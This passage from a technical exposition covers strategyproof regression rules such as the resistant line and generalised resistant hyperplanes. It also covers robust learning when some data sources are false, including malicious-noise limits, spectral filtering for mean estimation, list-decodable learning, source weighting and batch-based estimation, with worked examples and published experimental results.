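If the left group contains the sources at x = 0, 1 and 2 and the right group contains those at x = 3, 4 and 5, the median slopes from the three left sources are 0.18, 0.5 and about −0.03, so the resistant line has a slope of 0.18. The line is y = 1 + 0.18x, which passes through (0, 1) and (5, 1.9). Each group has one source above the line and one below it.

The source at x = 4, which wants a prediction of 3, now gets 1.72. It can no longer improve on this:

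| Report from the source at x = 4 | Fitted line | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | y = 1 + 0.18x | 1.72 |
| 10 | y = 1 + 0.18x | 1.72 |
| 1.8 | y = 1 + 0.18x | 1.72 |
| 1.5 | y = 1 + 0.125x | 1.5 |
| 0 | y = 1 | 1 |

These results match the median formula that every strategyproof rule must satisfy, with bounds of 1 and 1.72 for this source. Under least squares, the same source would get about 2.02 by reporting honestly and exactly 3 by reporting about 6.3.

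On honest data, the resistant line has a squared error of 3.73 here, against 3.18 for least squares. The gap can be much larger. Suppose the left group is (−10, 0), (−2, −2) and (−1, −1), and the right group is (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 0). The resistant line is y = x, because four of the six sources lie on it and the two outer sources cannot shift either median. Its squared error is 200, which is 21 times the minimum. If the outer sources were at −100 and 100, the ratio would be about 2,000. Huang and colleagues' lower bound of d + 1 applies to every strategyproof rule, including the resistant line. But the resistant line can do far worse than that bound, unlike their leverage-weighted rule.

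The learner can use ranks other than the median. Chen and colleagues prove that the line stays group strategyproof if the learner fixes any rank for each group, such as the second smallest residual on the left and the largest on the right, and chooses the line that makes the residuals at those ranks zero. For example, a head office that wants to avoid running short could set the largest residual in each group to zero. For the six sources, this gives y = 1 + 0.5x, which is at or above every reported value.

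### Groups for more than one feature

A model with d − 1 features and an intercept has d coefficients, and its grouped rule needs d groups. The groups are *publicly separable* if, for every way of dividing them into two sets, some flat boundary in feature space has the sets strictly on opposite sides. With one feature, the boundary is a single value of x. With two features, it is a straight line, and each of the three groups must be separable from the other two. Three clusters at the corners of a triangle satisfy this condition, but three in a row do not, because no straight line has the middle cluster on one side and both outer clusters on the other.

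An equivalent condition is that no flat boundary touches all d groups, counting the space between a group's members as part of the group. For example, a straight line can pass through three clusters in a row, but through at most two of three well-spaced clusters at the corners of a triangle.

Chen and colleagues' rule, the *generalised resistant hyperplane*, fixes a rank for each group and returns the plane that makes the residual of that rank zero in every group. If all the sources in a group have the same features and the rank is the middle one, the prediction for that group is the median of its reports. When features vary within groups, the learner must find one plane that satisfies all d conditions at once.

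The *ham sandwich theorem* suggests that such a plane should exist. By this theorem, one flat cut can halve d sets in d dimensions, wherever the sets are, such as two slices of bread and a slice of ham in three dimensions. Here the dimensions are the d − 1 features and the reported value. There may be more than one such cut. For example, if one group is at (1, 0), (3, 0.5) and (5, −1) and another is at (0, 0), (2, −1) and (4, 1.5), the lines y = 0 and y = x − 2.5 both have a median residual of zero in each group. For ranks other than the median, there may be no suitable cut.

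In 2010, Steiger and Zhao proved that the cut exists and is unique for any choice of ranks if the sets are separable and certain alignments do not occur. They define separation using all d dimensions, including the reported values. Chen and colleagues require separation in the public features alone, which lets them drop the condition on alignments and prove that no one gains by lying.

### Why no coalition can gain

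The proof depends on a *comparison lemma*: for any two different planes, one of them gives strictly higher predictions for every member of at least one group. The two planes give equal predictions along a flat boundary in feature space, if anywhere, with each plane higher on one side of it. No flat boundary touches all the groups, so at least one group lies entirely on one side. For two lines, this means they cannot cross within both the left group and the right group.

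The lemma shows that two planes cannot both satisfy the rule. Suppose two planes did, with the second higher than the first throughout some group whose rank is k. At least k members of that group lie on or below the first plane, so they lie strictly below the second. The k-th smallest residual under the second plane is therefore negative, not zero as the rule requires.

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to show that a suitable plane exists. Choosing one source from each group determines exactly one plane. Two groups of three sources give nine such choices and nine pairs of ranks. A line through two sources on the left and one on the right accounts for two of the choices and satisfies two of the rank pairs. Every other line or plane also accounts for as many choices as rank combinations, so the totals match. Since no combination of ranks can have more than one plane, each must have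 exactly one.

Proving group strategyproofness takes only a few more steps. As before, f is the fit when a coalition is honest, and g is the fit when it lies.

1. If f and g differ, some group has higher predictions under g for all its members, or lower predictions for all of them. Take the first case. The second is its mirror image.
2. Let k be the rank for that group. At least k of its members have values on or below f when the coalition is honest.
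3. If none of those members lied, they would all be strictly below g, and the k-th smallest residual would be negative. The rule requires it to be zero, so at least one of them lied.
4. That liar's true value is on or below f, and g has raised its prediction further above that value. It is therefore worse off.

As with minimising absolute errors, the guarantee does not cover a source that holds several records. In the regrouped example, suppose one owner cares about the total error of the two stores at x = 3 and x = 4, whose true values are 1 and 3. Honest reports give predictions of 1.54 and 1.72, with a total error of 1.82. If the owner reports 3 for both stores, the line becomes y = 1 + 0.5x, the predictions become 2.5 and 3, and the total error falls to 1.5. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their ideas could help design rules for sources that hold several records.

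### Where the proof needs public data

The comparison lemma needs separation in feature space, because the boundary between two planes lies there. Separation that relies on the reported values is not enough. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, the slanted line y = 0.25 + 0.5x separates the two interleaved sets, so they satisfy Steiger and Zhao's notion of separation but not the public one. If the learner requires a median residual of zero in both sets, honest reports give y = 4 − x and a prediction of 0 for the source at x = 4. By reporting −1 instead of 3, that source changes the line to y = 1 and raises its prediction to 1, which is closer to its true value.

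The count in steps 2 and 3 also requires the groups and ranks to be the same before and after the lie. The learner therefore can't follow the common practice of discarding outliers before fitting if it identifies them from the reports. Take the five stores with true estimates of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16. Suppose head office drops any report more than 5 away from the median and then takes the median of the rest, using the lower middle value if there are two. If every store reports honestly, head office drops the 16 and forecasts 9. If the fifth store instead reports 14, head office keeps all five reports and forecasts 10, which the fifth store prefers. Leaving out the middle third, as Tukey's version does, avoids this problem because that third depends only on public features.

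A learner can use prior knowledge by adding invented data points. Chen and colleagues note that this preserves the guarantee if the points are fixed in advance, much as adding phantoms does for a single forecast. They also tried adding phantom values directly to the medians in the formulas, but most of these attempts broke strategyproofness.

### A laboratory comparison with least squares

Perote and colleagues ran their experiment with 96 undergraduates at the University of Valencia, in twelve groups of eight. Six groups faced least squares and the other six faced a resistant line. Every group played 48 rounds.

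The experimenters presented the task as a tax declaration. In each round, the eight members of a group had public incomes of 2, 4, 6, ..., 16. Each member had a private "contribution", equal to income plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Participants reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the computer fitted a line to the reports. Each participant earned 5 units minus the distance between their true contribution and the fitted one, or nothing if the distance was more than 5. The resistant line used the three lowest incomes as its left group and the three highest as its right group, and left out the two in between.

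| Average result | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| The same, for income 2 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| The same, for income 16 | 4.23 | 1.48 |
| Fitted slope (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fitted intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

The distances measure how far reports were from the truth, not how many people lied. The difference between the rules is large compared with the random error and statistically significant (p = 0.004), even though each rule has only six independent groups. The difference also persisted over time. Under least squares, the average distance started at about 3.5 and fell to between 2.5 and 3, while under the resistant line it stayed near 1.5. The fitted slope and intercept differed significantly from their true values only under least squares, although six groups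 per rule are too few to detect a small bias in the resistant line.

People still misreported under the resistant line, where they had nothing to gain. Participants with incomes of 8 and 10 had no influence on the line, yet their reports were off by an average of 1.42 and 1.26, about as much as everyone else's. This suggests that much of the remaining misreporting came from confusion or indifference rather than an attempt to gain.

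The instructions may have widened the gap between the rules. The least squares instructions included a worked example in which a participant raised their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 by lying. The resistant line instructions showed one lie that made no difference and another that reduced the payoff. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to incentives they are shown, but weaker evidence that they would discover those incentives themselves.

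The results on earnings are also less clear than those on misreporting. At the stated exchange rate, a difference of 0.35 units per round should come to about 1.70 euros over the session, but the reported average payments differed by only 0.33 euros (17.03 for least squares and 17.36 for the resistant line). The abstract of the journal version, *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014), claims only that participants "never earn less" under the resistant line.

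### Whether every group can be large

A grouped rule ignores every source outside its groups, and a very small group gives a few people great influence over the fit. With one feature and no ties, the learner can always put half of the sources in each group. Chen and colleagues did not know whether, with two or more features, the learner can always find publicly separable groups that each contain at least a fixed share of the sources, however many sources there are.

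The answer is yes for points in *general position*, which means that no three sources lie on a line when there are two features, and no four lie on a plane when there are three. Bárány and Valtr (1998) proved the geometric result behind this, the *same-type lemma*, in *A Positive Fraction Erdős–Szekeres Theorem*. By this lemma, with two features, any three sets of points contain large subsets for which every triangle with one corner in each subset has the same orientation, meaning that going from the first subset to the second to the third is either always clockwise or always anticlockwise.

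The proof constructs exactly the boundaries that public separability requires. It relies on *centre points*. Every finite set of points on a map has a centre point, chosen so that any half of the map containing it also contains at least a third of the set. For two features, the proof works as follows:

1. Divide the sources into three equal sets in any way, and find a centre point for each.
2. Draw a straight line with the first centre point on one side and the other two on the other. From each set, keep only the sources on the same side as its own centre point. At least a third of each set remains.
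3. Find new centre points and repeat the step to separate the second set from the other two, then again for the third.

After three rounds, each group has at least 1/27 of its original set, or 1/81 of all the sources. In general, there are 2^(d−1) − 1 ways to divide d groups into two camps, and each round keeps at least 1/d of every set, so each group ends up with at least 1/d^(2^(d−1)) of all the sources.

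Bárány and Valtr note two changes that allow much larger groups. The first is to start with parallel strips instead of arbitrary sets, because strips are already separated from their neighbours. The second is to replace the centre points with ham sandwich cuts, which keep half of each set instead of 1/d. With two features, the learner divides the map into three vertical strips with equal numbers of sources and draws a line that halves the sources in each outer strip. The line also splits the middle strip, and the learner keeps the part with more sources, together with the halves of the outer strips on the opposite side of the line. Each group then has at least 1/6 of all the sources.

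The same two steps work with more features. Strips settle d − 1 of the divisions into camps in advance, and each of the remaining 2^(d−1) − d divisions removes at most half of what is left of each group. The guaranteed share is therefore (1/d) × 2^−(2^(d−1) − d).

| Coefficients (d) | Share from centre points | Share from strips and ham sandwich cuts | Largest possible equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
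| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/81 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 5 | about 1 in 150 billion | 1/10,240 | 1/5 |

These guarantees cover the worst arrangement of features, and real data may allow much larger groups. Still, the guaranteed group size shrinks so fast as coefficients are added that the guarantee is useful only for models with very few of them. With three features and 1,000 stores, the guarantee is four groups of about 16 stores each, and the rule might leave the other 900 or so unused.

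Later work improves the guarantee for models with many features. Bukh and Vasileuski (2023) prove in *New bounds for the same-type lemma* that, for points in general position, no flat boundary can touch all the subsets that the lemma produces. Any better constant for the lemma therefore applies to publicly separable groups too. But their constant is better than the one from strips and ham sandwich cuts only with 21 or more features, and at 21 features the guaranteed share is less than 1 in 2^2,000,000.

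Bárány and Valtr remark that their lemma also holds without general position, but separable groups may then be tiny or may not exist. Suppose the two features are floor area and whether a store is in an airport, and 99 percent of the stores are not in airports. Those stores all lie on one straight line. If each of the three groups contained one of those stores, the line would touch all three groups, and the groups would not be separable. One group must therefore consist entirely of airport stores, so it can have at most 1 percent of the total. Yes-or-no features are common in real data, and each one limits the size of the smallest group in this way.

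## Learning when some of the data is arbitrary

Strategyproof rules do not protect a learner against adversarial sources. But the learner can still limit the harm these sources do if they supply at most a fraction ε of the records.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study learners that predict a yes-or-no answer when an adversary can replace each record, with probability ε, with anything it chooses. They prove that, for almost any class of prediction rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε/(1 − ε), however much data and computing power it has. If 10 percent of records are malicious, the limit is 11.1 percent.

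The proof constructs two possible worlds that look the same to the learner. In a simplified version, head office wants to predict which stores will sell out of a coat. Eight ninths of the stores are in cities, and these always sell out. The rest are in airports, where either every store sells out or none does. Out of 1,000 records, 100 are false:

| True state of the world | City, sold out | Airport, sold out | Airport, did not sell out |
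|---|---|---|---|
| Airport stores sell out | 800 honest | 100 honest | 100 false |
| Airport stores do not sell out | 800 honest | 100 false | 100 honest |

The learner sees 800, 100 and 100 records in both worlds. Any prediction it makes for airport stores is wrong in one of the two worlds, and airport stores are 11.1 percent of the total. More data would not help, because a million records would have the same proportions. A higher ε would not help either, because the adversary can leave the surplus records honest.

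The adversary does much more damage than random errors would because it aims all its false records at the airport stores. If one answer in ten were flipped by chance instead, about 90 percent of the airport records would still be correct, and the learner could go with the majority. For many problems, efficient learners can reach any accuracy short of 100 percent as long as the rate of random flips stays below one half.

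A learner can come fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li show that, given enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records gives an error of at most about 4ε. Finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computation, though, and what efficient learners can tolerate depends on the adversary's exact powers. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an adversary that corrupts a random subset of the records with one that sees all the data before picking which records to corrupt. The two are equally hard to withstand if the learner has to cope with every possible distribution of features. If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption. For some problems, for example, an efficient learner tolerates the first adversary at some rate of corruption but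 fails against the second at a thousandth of that rate.

### Averages of many numbers

Much of machine learning consists of estimating averages. Gradient descent, for example, repeatedly averages corrections computed from many records. Suppose each record is a list of d numbers, and the honest records follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction. The goal is an estimate close to this mean in straight-line distance.

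When each record is a single number and the honest values are normally distributed, no estimate of their mean has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Suppose an adversary adds records until 10 percent of the data is false. If all the false values are high, the median of the data falls at the 55.6th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high. Any other method can be at least this far off, because two normal distributions with means 0.28 standard deviations apart overlap so much that false records can make them look identical, and any single estimate must be off by at least 0.14 for one of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this argument to show that the error is at least proportional to ε, the fraction of the data that is false, in any number of dimensions.

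When each record contains d numbers, the obvious extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. If each median is off by 0.14, the total error is 0.14√d by Pythagoras, which is 2.8 for d = 400. Discarding records that lie far from the rest can miss false records, because honest records are also far from the mean when d is large, at a distance of about √d, or 20 in this case. For example, if the true mean is zero and every false record has the value 1 in all 400 coordinates, each false record is exactly 20 from the mean, about as far as an honest one.

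| Estimate, with d = 400 and 10 percent false records | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean, with or without discarding records further away than 40 | 2.0 |
| Median of each coordinate | 2.8 |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the records) | about 2.2 |
| Lowest error that any method can guarantee | at least 0.14 |

The coordinate-wise median is worse than the mean here because it treats a value of 1 the same as a value of a million. The errors of all these estimates grow in proportion to ε√d. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives the calculation for discarding distant records, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives it for the geometric median. The Tukey median avoids this growth in error by considering every direction at once, but the fastest known algorithms for it take time exponential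 in d.

### Filtering

Each false record in the example looks ordinary on its own, and each coordinate has a variance of 0.99, which also seems normal. But the false records all lie in the same direction from the mean. Along that diagonal, the honest records are centred on 0 with a variance of 1 and the false records are all at 20, so the variance of the whole dataset is 36.9.

An adversary cannot shift the mean much without also raising the variance in the direction of the shift. To shift the mean by s, false records that make up a share ε of the data must lie an average of s/ε from the true mean in that direction, which adds roughly s²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 2 adds about 40 and a shift of 0.3 adds about 0.9. False records scattered in different directions add little variance in any one direction, but the learner can safely leave them in because their effects on the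 mean largely cancel out.

The 2016 paper turned this observation into an algorithm, *spectral filtering*:

1. Discard any records that are impossibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining records, and find the direction in which they vary most (the matrix's top eigenvector).
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would give, stop and return the mean.
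4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the centre along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more records than the assumed distribution allows, and remove those records.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the first pass finds the diagonal and removes the false records. Against a subtler attack, step 4 removes some honest records too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for normal data and small enough ε, more than two thirds of the records removed in each pass are false, so the data keeps getting cleaner. Each pass removes at least one record, so the process must end. The learner can also reduce records' weights according to their squared distance along the suspicious direction, instead of removing them. Many recent methods use this softer version, according to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026).

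The error depends on what the learner can assume about the honest records. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of records, the guarantees are:

| Assumption about honest records | Error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε |

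Neither error grows with d. The first row has a logarithm because an adversary that replaces records can also delete extreme honest ones. Deleting them changes the variance of the honest data by about ε log(1/ε), so the test in step 3 must tolerate a change of that size, and the adversary can hide a small shift within that margin.

The error in the second row is the best possible, up to a constant. Suppose 1 percent of honest records have the value 10 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is about 1. An adversary that controls 1 percent of the data can change all the 10s to 0s. The learner then cannot distinguish this distribution from one that is always 0, so its estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. The error could be arbitrarily large if the rare value could be, so any bound on the error requires some assumption about extreme honest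 values.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested filtering on simulated data with 10 percent false records and between 100 and 400 dimensions. A naive implementation often removed no false records, so they developed ways to tune the cutoff, including adjusting it until the filter removed roughly a share ε of the data. The filter's error was then almost the same as that of averaging only the honest records, while the errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the number of dimensions. The pattern held for the several kinds of false data they tried, but they did not search for the attack that would hurt their filter most. The tuning requires a rough idea of ε. The estimator in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* achieves the error in the first row without knowing ε, provided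 ε is below about 28 percent.

They also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A standard two-dimensional summary of this data closely resembles a map of Europe. Adding false records destroyed the resemblance, and filtering mostly restored it. But the filter also removed real people, especially from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four records. The theory assumes that all honest records come from one distribution, so a small group that really is different looks like an attack. Knowing each person's country would show that the four Turkish records belong together, but not whether they are honest.

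### When most of the data is false

If at least half of the records may be false, the false ones can look just as plausible as the honest ones, so the learner cannot in general find a single right answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two goals that remain achievable. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also has a few records known to come from the honest distribution and must return a single answer.

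Let α be the honest share of the records. The list can be short because each candidate for the mean needs support from a share α of the records, and hardly any records can support two candidates that are far apart. For normal data with α = 1/4, this allows at most about eight widely separated candidates.

Charikar and colleagues prove that, if the honest records have variance at most σ² in every direction, an efficient algorithm can produce a short list containing an answer within about σ/√α of the true mean, ignoring constants and logarithms. For α = 1/4 that is 2σ, in any number of dimensions. The algorithm fits the data by solving an optimisation problem whose optimal value is low when all the records are honest. If the value is high, the algorithm treats the records responsible as outliers. The same approach works for regression and other models that minimise a convex loss.

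Choosing from a list of m answers takes only about log m verified records, far fewer than the learner would need if it had only verified records to work with. In 400 dimensions, the average of ten verified records is typically 6.3 standard deviations from the true mean, because the errors in all 400 coordinates add up. To choose between two candidates, the learner only has to compare them along the line that joins them, so errors in other directions do not matter.

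A list of answers can also substitute for verified records. If some method works with k verified records, a learner with none can draw about (1/α)ᵏ random sets of k records from the untrusted data and run the method on each. At least one set is likely to contain only honest records. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the list has about 100 answers.

For a long time, even the best answer on the list was rather inaccurate. For normal data with variance 1, every efficient method had an error of at least order √log(1/α), which is unavoidable if the list's length is only polynomial in 1/α. Earlier methods looked for a well-behaved set of records that overlapped with the honest ones. Such a set could contain all the honest records or only, say, the top quarter of them in some direction, whose mean is 1.27 too high, and these methods can't distinguish the two cases.

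Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can achieve any target error t. The required length is

L = exp(C log²(1/α)/t²),

where C is a constant, and they prove that no method can do with a list much shorter than this. The length does not depend on d. The proof assigns each point in space to its nearest candidate and asks how often an honest record would land in its own candidate's region. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1/α. They shrink as candidates move closer together, but slowly enough that only a limited number of candidates can be at least t apart.

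The learner can then pick an answer with error t using about (log L)/t² verified records. With α = 1/4, t = 0.5 and C = 1, the list has L ≈ 2,200 entries and the learner needs about 31 verified records. Without the untrusted data, it would need about 4d verified records for the same error, or 1,600 in 400 dimensions. For t = 0.1, it needs about 19,000 verified records with the untrusted data and 100d without it, so the untrusted data reduces the number of verified records needed only when d is above about 190.

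These savings are theoretical for now. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d when α and t are fixed, but it needs more than eᴸ untrusted records, which is more than anyone could collect even for a list of a few hundred.

### Weighting sources against a reference set

A learner with some verified data can use it to judge whole sources instead of choosing from a list. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, do this with a small *reference set* of clean records. For each source, they look for the model whose average error differs most between that source's data and the reference set. The size of this difference is the source's *discrepancy*, Dᵢ. If a source's discrepancy is low, every model in the class performs about as well on its data as on clean data, so training on it should do little harm.

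The learner then gives each source a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, by minimising

Σ wᵢDᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours using as much data as possible, and the learner chooses λ by testing different values on the reference set. Finally, it trains a model on all the data with these weights.

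Suppose the reference set has 100 records, a single outside source has 900, and λ = 1. If the outside source has a discrepancy of 0, it gets a weight of 0.9, the same as its share of the records. Its weight falls to 0.74 at a discrepancy of 0.05, and to 0 at a discrepancy of 0.1 or more.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products. They classified reviews of one product as positive or negative, using 100 reviews of that product as the reference set and 100 reviews of each other product as additional data. The average error was 28.9 percent, compared with 30.1 percent using the reference set alone and 31.2 percent weighting all the data equally. The gain is small, and none of the data was deliberately falsified.

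A second experiment involved real corruption. The researchers divided animal photographs into one clean reference set and 59 other sources of 500 images each, and corrupted some of the sources by, for example, shuffling the labels or blurring the images. Testing 85 prediction tasks with six kinds of corruption gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources:

| Corrupted sources (out of 59) | Significantly better than using the reference set alone | Significantly better than using all data equally |
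|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 |

None of the remaining comparisons showed a significant difference. The method therefore works even with a large corrupted majority, and when every outside source is corrupt, it does as well as the reference set alone. The evidence is weaker for deliberate attacks. The theory treats each source's records as independent draws from that source's own distribution, and none of the six kinds of corruption was designed to fool the weighting. A source that knew the reference set could try to match it closely while including some harmful records.

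### Spot checks in a crowd

A manager who can't verify data in advance may still be able to check some of it afterwards. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to pick out the best share β of many items using a crowd's quality ratings. Only a share α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude. The manager also rates a few items personally, after the crowd has finished, so dishonest raters cannot adapt to those ratings.

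These checks are essential if the reliable raters are a minority, because the dishonest raters could behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled. No one could then tell from the crowd's ratings alone which group was right.

The method assumes that the reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best. They should therefore form one cluster containing a share α of the crowd, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. Two raters will rarely have rated any of the same items, so the learner can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates a full list of favourite items for every rater at once. It chooses lists that fit the observed ratings while limiting how much the lists can vary across the crowd (by limiting the nuclear norm of the matrix of choices). It then averages the lists that agree best with the manager's own ratings.

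Every rater's list has the same length. Without this restriction, a spammer could gain influence by giving top marks to half of the items when honest raters favour only a tenth.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the manager will accept a selection whose average quality is at most t below the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager has to rate 1/(βt²) items and each rater has to rate 1/(βα³t⁴). Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, as long as there are about as many raters as items. For β = 1/2, α = 1/2 and t = 0.2, the manager rates about 50 items, which is close to the minimum. Each rater has to rate about 10,000, or 80,000 if only a quarter of raters are reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for raters is probably higher than necessary.

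Checks can be more efficient if the manager chooses which items to check. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) train a classifier on labels from a crowd with a dishonest majority. Suppose 30 percent of the workers are honest and always right. If more than 70 percent of the crowd agree on a label, at least one of them is honest, so the label is correct. If fewer agree, the manager checks the item and dismisses everyone who got it wrong, which removes at least 30 percent of the crowd and no honest workers. Two such checks reduce a crowd of 100 to at most 49, of whom 30 are honest, so a majority vote is then reliable. The full theorem allows honest workers an error rate below α/16. The number of checks depends on α but not on the amount of data.

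*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that learning can work with a tiny share of honest reviewers if the crowd is very large. Each reviewer gives yes-or-no answers about r randomly chosen items, and honest reviewers get each one wrong with probability p. The learner is also given the true answers for a few random items, and the number it needs does not grow with the total number of items. It can then recover nearly all the other answers if the honest share is above 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ, which is 1 in 1,024 when each reviewer gives ten answers and honest reviewers make no errors.

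The threshold is exact. Suppose r = 2 and exactly a quarter of reviewers are honest. For a pair of items whose true answers are both yes, that quarter says yes to both. The other reviewers can split equally among the three remaining combinations, so that all four are equally common and the data gives no information about which is true. If the honest share is even slightly larger, more than a quarter of reviewers give the true combination, and the learner can rule out at least one of the others.

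The method also applies when nobody is lying and the "honest" reviewers are just the group of interest. For example, a company with a large, anonymous set of product reviews might want to know what students think. It could ask some known students about a few products and use their answers to extract the views of all the students in the data. It would need to verify student status only for those it asks. The main obstacle is that the number of reviewers must exceed the number of items to the power r, where r is the number of answers each reviewer gives. For 1,000 products, two answers each would require over a million reviewers, and three each would require over a billion.

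All of this depends on knowing which answers came from the same reviewer. With one answer per reviewer, the threshold rises to one half, even if honest reviewers never make mistakes.

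## Knowing which records came from the same source

When a learner can group records by source, a liar has to make a whole batch look plausible, not just each record. Suppose 1,000 honest sources each toss the same fair coin 100 times and report the results, while another 100 sources report only heads. The learner has to estimate the chance of heads.

Pooling all 110,000 tosses gives 60,000 heads, or 0.545. The pooled data can't show that this estimate is wrong, because honest tosses of a slightly biased coin would look the same. Grouping the tosses by source exposes the error, since about 42 percent of the sources report fewer than 50 heads, while a coin with a 0.545 chance of heads would produce so few in only about 16 percent of batches. The learner can instead take the median of the sources' shares of heads. That estimate is usually 0.51 and sometimes 0.50, and it averages about 0.507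 over many repetitions, which reduces the error from 0.045 to 0.007.

Subtler lies would not help the liars. If each reported 60 heads, the median would be the same as before, and even the pooled estimate would be only 0.509.

### How the error depends on batch size

An honest source's share of heads varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√k for k tosses, or 0.05 for 100 tosses. If a small share ε of the sources lie, they can move the median in proportion to ε times this standard deviation, so the error is of order ε/√k, compared with order ε for pooled data. With 10,000 tosses per source, the same 100 liars could move the median by about 0.0006.

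*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) proved that the same improvement is possible when each record can take many values. One of its examples is learning which words people mean by a particular typo. Each phone user supplies too little data to answer this alone, and some users may be saboteurs. The paper measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest mistake in the estimated probability of any set of words.

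For every set of words, the method counts how many of each source's k records fall in the set, then looks for a probability that would produce roughly those counts if nearly all sources were honest. It then finds a single distribution that agrees with the estimates for all the sets. With 20 words there are about a million sets, and with 200 words there are about 10⁶⁰, so the method is practical only for short word lists. The proof requires that fewer than one source in 900 lies.

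Even with unlimited sources, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than ε/√k. Suppose 10 percent of the sources lie (ε = 0.1), each source reports 100 tosses of the same coin (k = 100), and the chance of heads is either 0.4965 or 0.5035. Each coin produces some numbers of heads slightly more often than the other coin does. The liars submit batches with the numbers of heads that the true coin produces less often than the other coin would. The coins are so similar that 10 percent of the batches is enough to make the data look the same whichever coin is real. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least 0.0035 for one of the coins. In general, Qiao and Valiant's two coins differ by ε/√(2k), and no learner can guarantee an error below half that difference.

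Honest sources may also differ from one another. People with wider fingers, for example, make different typos. If every honest source's distribution is within η of the target distribution, the achievable error is of order η + ε/√k. The η term is unavoidable because all the honest sources might differ from the target in the same way. Larger batches therefore stop helping much once ε/√k falls below η. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this happens at around 100 records per source, ignoring constants.

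### Faster algorithms

A faster algorithm has to find suspicious batches without checking every set of words. Comparing each batch with the overall word frequencies does not work, because an honest batch can differ greatly from them. If 1,000 words are equally likely and each source supplies 100 records, an honest batch misses at least 900 of the words. The distance between its frequencies and the true frequencies is then at least 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

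*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) looks for sets of words whose frequency varies too much between sources. The learner calculates how much variance to expect from a set's average frequency and compares it with the actual variance. The comparison is necessary because the variance between honest sources depends on the set's true probability. With 100 records per source, the variance is 0.0025 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0001 for a probability of 0.01, so an attack could raise the smaller variance tenfold and still leave it below the larger one. In the coin example, an average of 0.545 implies a variance of about 0.0025, but with 100 sources reporting only heads, the actual variance is about 0.023.

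Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each pair of words, compute how their frequencies vary together across the batches, and subtract what the average frequencies imply. This gives one matrix, from which the learner can calculate the excess variance of any set.
2. Find a set with a large excess. Finding the largest is too slow, but a known approximation method finds one with at least 56 percent of the largest excess in polynomial time.
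3. If the excess is small, stop and average the remaining batches.
4. Otherwise, find the median frequency of that set across sources. Give each batch a score equal to its squared distance from the median, or zero if it is fairly close.
5. Delete batches at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Then return to step 1.

With high probability, the honest batches have a low total score, so a high total must come mainly from liars. Jain and Orlitsky prove that each deletion removes a liar's batch with probability at least 95 percent. The algorithm's error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), which is only slightly above the limit. For ε = 0.1, the extra factor is about 1.5.

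The constants in the proof are much less favourable. In the coin example, "fairly close" would mean within 0.68 of the median, so even the sources that reported only heads would score zero. Jain and Orlitsky instead chose the parameters for their experiments by simulation. With 1,000 records per source and 40 percent of the sources false, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as averaging only the honest batches, and far more accurate than pooling. It still worked well with 49 percent of the sources false. They tried false distributions at various distances from the true one and reported the worst results. Distributions at a moderate distance did the most harm, because the algorithm easily detected distant ones and close ones did little damage.

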